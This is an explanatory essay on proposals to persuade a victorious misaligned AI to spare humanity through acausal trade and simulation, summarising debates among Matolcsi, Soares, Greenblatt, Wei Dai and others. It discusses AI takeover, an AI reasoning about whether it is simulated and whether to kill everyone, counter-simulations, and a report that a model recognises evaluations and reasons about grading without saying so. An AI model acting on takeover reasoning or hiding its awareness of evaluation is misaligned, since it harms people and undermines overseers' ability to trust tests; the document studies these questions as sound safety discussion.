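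The test also cut the prize from $1 million to $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes, and Gemini became much less confident. DeepSeek and Grok each worked out that one box was worth about $990 and two boxes about $1,010, assuming a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time, but Grok still took one. At that accuracy, the evidential and functional theories would also recommend both boxes, so Grok's choice doesn't fit any of the theories that its first answer seemed to support. Each model answered only a few times and was asked for its "personal" view, which may have affected the results.

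DTBench's tentative plan is to measure updatelessness separately, mostly by adding questions on which updating and updateless reasoners disagree. To find out which prior a model would use, a test would also have to vary the fact that the model must set aside. It could present separate muggings about a coin, a distant digit of pi, whether 91 is prime and whether alignment is possible, and tell the model each time that it has lost. The cases in which the model still paid would indicate what its prior leaves open.

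However, a model that agrees to hand over an imaginary $100 gives up nothing, and it may be giving the answer it thinks its examiners want. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 often recognises when it is being evaluated and reasons about how it will be graded, without always saying so.

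## Whether the winning humans would pay, and whether the bargain needs updatelessness

Humans who win are in much the same position as an AI that has won. They know the outcome, their own world is safe, and giving away planets won't help anyone in it. They would give planets away only to help people in other worlds, or because they feel bound by a decision they made when they still feared losing.

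Matolcsi wanted to commit himself in advance for this reason. In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he wrote that he now fears an AI killing everyone he loves, so giving up a small part of the universe to prevent it seems an obviously good deal. But after a million years of safety, with all his friends alive, ten planets might seem too much to give up for one. He wanted to tell his future self to honour the bargain anyway.

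### What a promise made now is worth

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research advised Matolcsi not to promise this. He thought people should commit only to thinking the argument through once superintelligence has arrived, and to paying if it still seems right. He wrote that acausal trade could be very scary, so nobody should make stronger commitments than necessary. Matolcsi shared the worry, because nobody yet knows how to handle blackmail in such trades. But he didn't want to promise only careful thought, because a future self with nothing at stake might decide on reflection that he is a total utilitarian after all, and not pay.

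Wei Dai doubted that anyone can make such a commitment, since nothing we do today would bind us later. He compared it to a child declaring that if he ever has lots of money, he will spend it all on comic books and action figures. When the child grows up, he ignores the declaration. Matolcsi replied that a child who solemnly promised one hundred-millionth of his future money would usually keep his word, and that this is all the bargain requires.

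Wei Dai answered that even this share would matter more to future utilitarians than it does to us. The more money people have today, the less they value extra money, partly because they run out of good ways to spend it. Someone who can turn matter directly into whatever they ultimately value may never run out. Wei Dai thought people today might pay in case they owe something to their former selves, but that future people probably wouldn't see it that way.

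Another commenter, Anthony DiGiovanni, asked how Wei Dai could say this, given that an updateless agent also has to honour choices it would no longer make. Wei Dai replied that he no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory, although he knows of no better specific approach. If his future self follows something like it, that will be because he thinks it is right, not because of an old commitment. He was even more opposed to building the theory into AIs, which might then never stop using it. An AI may be able to rewrite itself so that it has to spare humans, but humans have no comparable way to make their future selves keep their side of the bargain.

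Matolcsi later softened his pledge. He said that if humanity wins and he lives to see it, he will remember how frightening the time before was. He will then argue for something like his scheme, and spend a significant part of his own resources on it if necessary, as long as no serious objection has turned up and it means giving up only a small part of the universe. He invited others to say the same.

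The scheme would need few supporters. Matolcsi imagined the people alive today dividing the universe equally. He estimated that a year's delay loses the AI at most one hundred-millionth of the reachable resources, which is the share 80 people out of eight billion would own. To offer ten times that loss, 800 people would have to give up everything, or 80,000 people one percent each. Soares doubted that the deal would be worthwhile even without transaction costs, because he guessed that one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones. Matolcsi replied that many people clearly disagree, and that a future in which they couldn't spend their own share as they liked would not be very good.

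### What the payment has to depend on

General kindness towards AIs gives the winning AI no reason to spare humans, because only a reward for sparing them would do that. Matolcsi thinks we should give planets to the AIs that work for us, and he would usually let a simulated AI that refused to cooperate live on a server, but neither is a reward for sparing humans.

Caring about the humans who lost can give the winners a reason to hand over planets, because the way to help those humans is to reward AIs for sparing them. But the winners also have to believe that handing over planets makes a difference in worlds they cannot reach. A causal decision theorist doesn't believe this, so he keeps his planets however much he cares about the people in those worlds. The bargain therefore needs winners who are updateless, who treat their own choice as evidence about what happens elsewhere, or who simply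 keep promises.

Even altruists who meet this condition may prefer to help in other ways. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was not sure he would rather save humanity in other universes than recreate the Earth as a reserve in his own, which seemed a lot easier to him. A reserve might satisfy someone who wants more worlds in which people live on, but it gives AIs in other universes no reason to leave people alive.

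Soares also wondered how much of the help would depend on an agreement. When people say they would buy back aliens killed by a misaligned AI and give them good lives, they don't usually add that the aliens must be the sort who would have done the same for us. To him this looked more like kindness than a contract, though he conceded that the share of aliens acting on a contract isn't negligible.

A civilisation might also rely on others to contribute. Tom Davidson's *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* (2026) argues that anyone who simulates the Earth, even for entertainment, will learn things that acausal traders want to know, such as who ends up with power and whether they are willing to trade. One reader replied that there are too many civilisations to simulate them all, so traders would have to simulate a sample and use statistics to decide how to treat the rest. A civilisation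 outside the sample could then benefit without contributing, and the trade might collapse if enough of them did so.

The reply was that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each is simulated a million times on average. Simulators could then watch how each simulated civilisation treats the ones it simulates, and reward only those that give rewards themselves. If this worked, victorious humans would have a selfish reason to keep their side of the bargain, since they might be in somebody else's simulation. The reply left open whether civilisations could reach such an arrangement.

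Humans might also have a good reason to refuse payment to a particular AI. Matolcsi would not give ten planets to an AI that would do something atrocious with them, so he would look for a substitute that it liked as much. An AI that loves fox hunting could instead have thirty planets if it hunted only robot foxes that feel nothing. Where no compromise is possible, the AI can expect no payment, so the bargain gives it no reason to spare the Earth.

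Rewarding AIs only for what they do after a takeover could encourage takeovers. Matolcsi therefore adds a rule for a capable AI that could have schemed but chose to let its makers train it to share human values. Humans would save a copy of that AI from before its values changed, revive it later, and reward it at least as well as an AI that took over and then handed power to an aligned successor.

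### Predicting the payers during a takeover

Greenblatt pointed out that the AI loses most by sparing humans during the takeover and immediately afterwards, when it may not yet be good at prediction. Humans who win will have a superintelligence to help them work out what the AI would have done, but the AI has to use whatever abilities it has when it takes over to judge whether those humans would have kept the bargain.

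If the AI can't tell whether the winning humans would pay, it will treat the humans in its own world the same way whether or not they would. The winners can work this out, so they conclude that paying will not have saved anybody, and they keep their planets. The AI can follow the same reasoning, so it expects nothing and takes the Earth. An updateless AI has this problem too, because it also gives up a planet only if it expects payment in worlds where humans win.

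A little predictive ability might be enough, though. Let *d* be how much more likely the AI is to spare humans if the winners are the sort who pay. Suppose *q* is 0.18, the winners would give ten planets, and saving an Earth in another world is worth 100 planets to them. Before the outcome is known, their expected loss from being the sort who pay is at most 0.18 × 10 = 1.8 planets, and their expected gain is 0.82 × *d* × 100 = 82*d* planets. They should pay if *d* is above about 2 percentage points. If *d* is zero, they should keep their planets, however much they value the people they would like to save.

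Greenblatt first argued that commitments matter only under narrow assumptions, because people who care as much about other universes as about their own can decide later to honour the bargain, and updateless people will honour it anyway. He later thought that a well-specified binding commitment might work where prediction fails. An AI that can't predict what people will decide might still be able to read a promise. This makes Wei Dai's doubts about binding promises more serious.

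A promise from humans in the AI's own world is also not enough, because those humans have lost. Greenblatt noted that the aliens or other human branches who would actually keep the human side of the bargain need to make similar commitments. Our promise is only evidence about whether they would do so. Matolcsi says he wrote the post mainly to give a future AI this evidence.

The AI could put off the decision instead. One commenter suggested that it might leave people alive until it can run powerful simulations to find out whether anyone would pay, then kill them if nobody would. The reply was that most of the expected losses from keeping people alive come before the AI can run such simulations. It could avoid much of this loss by killing everyone and scanning their brains, but that is not what people want from the bargain. Greenblatt later estimated that sparing humans would probably delay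 the AI by less than a month, which suggests that it would lose little by waiting once its control is secure. Waiting until then would not help the people whose deaths would have made the takeover easier.

### An AI that does not know it has won

An AI that updates on everything it sees may still not know that it has won, if simulated AIs see the same things. In Matolcsi's example, evolved life aligns its AI in half of all branches and runs two simulations of a takeover in each of those branches. There are then two simulated AIs for every real one that took over, so an AI that knows only this and gives every copy equal weight should put the chance that it is simulated at two thirds. An AI that first asked which kind of branch it was in, and only then which copy it was, would put the chance at one half.

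A commenter called dxu objected that an ideal reasoner gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. A simulated AI seems to take longer to describe than a real one, because one has to specify a branch of the universe and then a particular simulation within it. Matolcsi replied that describing the real AI also requires specifying the Earth, which takes about as long as specifying a distant planet with a server on it. If necessary, humans could let biological life evolve on that planet and watch it build an AI, without a computer simulation.

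If the AI simply wants as many planets as possible for itself, its uncertainty has the same effect as updatelessness. Suppose that humans who win divide a total payment of *y* planets among *s* simulated AIs. By counting copies, an AI gives being simulated and being real the odds *q* × *s* to 1 − *q*. Sparing humans gains it *y*/*s* planets if it is simulated and loses it *c* if it is real, so it should spare them when

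*q* · *s* · (*y*/*s*) > (1 − *q*)*c*.

The number of simulations cancels out, leaving *qy* > (1 − *q*)*c*. This is the same condition the updateless AI faces with perfect prediction, and for ten planets against one the threshold is again 1/11. But this *q* reflects everything the AI has learned except whether it is simulated. If the AI is certain that alignment was impossible, *q* is zero and it knows that no victorious humans are simulating it.

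Soares said that the number of simulations makes no difference to an AI that cares about the whole of reality. It can matter to an AI that cares about the survival of whichever copy it is. Matolcsi offers such an AI a 50 percent chance of survival if it spares humans and at most 25 percent if it harms them. Suppose that *q* is one in a thousand and that sparing humans lowers a real AI's chance of survival by one percentage point. With one simulation in each human-win world, the AI is almost certainly real, so it takes the Earth. With a million, it is about 99.9 percent sure that it is simulated, so it spares humans.

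Soares thought the offer becomes a threat in this case, because the AI would be better off if humans had never made it, and humans would have no reason to make it to an AI that was sure to refuse. He expected a sane AI to ignore it. Matolcsi said he wanted every simulated AI to be glad it had been created, partly so that his offer would not count as a threat. Greenblatt agreed that the offer could be a threat and preferred to set the case aside. Soares added that if the scheme works only on an AI that is foolish in one particular way, somebody has to make the AI foolish in that way, which he thought no easier than aligning it.

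Matolcsi thought his critics were too confident that the first AI to take over would be an updateless maximiser of expected utility. He saw a decent chance that it would be something like a causal decision theorist. Such an AI might eventually lose everything to cleverer simulators, but humans might be the first simulators it thought of. Humans could divide the resources they offer among a million simulations with almost no extra resources, and this might persuade an AI that acausal trade alone would not persuade.

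In the discussion under *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, one participant wrote that every existing decision theory has serious flaws, so nobody can be very sure that acausal trade happens, and that whoever is simulating us may follow a theory that doesn't recommend it. Another replied that even causal decision theory allows trade based on simulations. An AI inside the simulation can reason causally and doesn't need to be updateless, because sparing humans there causes the reward. But the humans running the simulation need some reason beyond causal reasoning to give real planets to a simulated AI, since this can't affect any AI that has really won.

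### Counter-simulations and other obstacles

Lucius Bushnaq replied under Matolcsi's post that "two can play this game", since an AI that wins can also simulate its younger self. Suppose humans have a one in a thousand chance of winning and run a million simulations if they do. The AI wins 999 times as often, so it needs far fewer simulations per victory to outnumber theirs. If it runs 100,000 each time it wins, a young AI that estimates its odds by counting copies of itself would put the chance that it is in a human simulation at only about 1 percent. Bushnaq thought the AI's simulations could be short and crude.

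The extra copies don't by themselves change the comparison for an AI that adds up planets. They reduce the probability that it is in a simulation run by humans and the probability that it is real and has a planet to lose by the same factor. To change the AI's behaviour, the simulating AI would have to reward copies that took everything. Matolcsi argued that these rewards would use most of the resources, and that an AI with linear utility would struggle to offer more than people who care about the Earth would.

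However, an AI may lose nothing by rewarding copies that share its goals, since they would make the same paperclips it would. If the young AI cares about paperclips everywhere, this reward doesn't tempt it, because those paperclips would exist anyway. If it cares only about its own survival, the reward could matter a great deal. Matolcsi mentions an AI that conquers the universe, simulates its younger self many times and grants every copy eternal life, but he didn't know how to reason about this case.

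Bushnaq doubted there would be a simulation arms race. He expected something more like ordinary negotiation, where a side with a small chance *p* of winning a fight keeps roughly a fraction *p* of what is at stake. He couldn't say whether humanity's share would secure an hour of survival, a year or a billion years. Greenblatt replied that a hundred-millionth of the expected resources should be enough to keep people from being killed.

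An AI could also infer from the simulators' scruples that it is real. Matolcsi insists that every being humans create should eventually be glad to have been created. If an AI is miserable and nothing could ever make it glad to exist, it can conclude that humans like him would not have simulated it. It could then kill everyone without worrying about a reward. He would not rule out simulating sentient AIs, because if humans never simulated them, a sentient AI would know that it was real.

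An AI might also not take seriously the idea that it could be in a simulation. Matolcsi guesses that an AI too stubborn to consider this would struggle to carry out a complicated takeover, but he admits that some politically shrewd people would never act on such an argument. One commenter says that humans are confused about how to reason from their own existence and wrongly assume that a superintelligence will share their confusion.

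An ordinary causal trade could also motivate an AI that is certain its victory is real. Soares noted that a civilisation expanding through the same universe could openly offer the AI one star in exchange for its makers and give the makers a second, instead of hiding behind a simulation and later giving the AI two stars for leaving one to its makers. Expecting such an offer would give the AI a reason to keep its makers, but stored copies would be enough. The civilisation might also want them for purposes that the makers would hate.

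### Cooperation between similar reasoners

A large enough universe may contain many agents who reason as the AI does but want different things. If the AI does something for their goals, this is evidence that they do something for its goals. Cooperating on this basis is usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds. It doesn't require the AI to act on its prior from before it knew it won, because the other agents exist now and the AI's knowledge that it won doesn't rule them out.

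This kind of cooperation requires weaker assumptions about decision theory than updateless trade does. Roughly, the AI must be willing to cooperate with its twin in a prisoner's dilemma, which is rational under several theories, including evidential decision theory with ordinary updating. No one has to simulate a particular partner. But the AI must care about what happens in other worlds, and its choice must be correlated enough with those of agents who could help it.

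The same inequality shows how much correlation the bargain needs. Suppose that human-win worlds really exist and have a branch weight of 0.18, and let *d* now be the increase in the probability that the humans there pay if AIs like this one spare people. If the AI gives up one planet to get ten, sparing people is worthwhile when 0.18 × *d* × 10 > 0.82, so *d* must exceed about 46 percentage points. On Greenblatt's more generous terms, where the AI gets a hundred times what it gives up, about 5 points are enough.

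A 46-point correlation between a paperclip AI and humans in another branch would be surprisingly strong. Humans who ask a superintelligence to decide for them might resemble the AI more, since very capable reasoners would then be making both decisions. As a commenter under *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* pointed out, Davidson has written that acausal cooperation depends on agents' decision theories and on how correlated they think they are.

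The AI might also find better ways to please its partners than sparing humans. If most of the agents correlated with it want staples, they gain nothing from a living Earth, so the AI would do more for them by making staples. Humans benefit only if enough of those agents care about them. In the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Faville said he was very unsure how evidential cooperation would work out, but he put the chance that something like it saves us at about 15 percent, half his conditional estimate for insurance trades.
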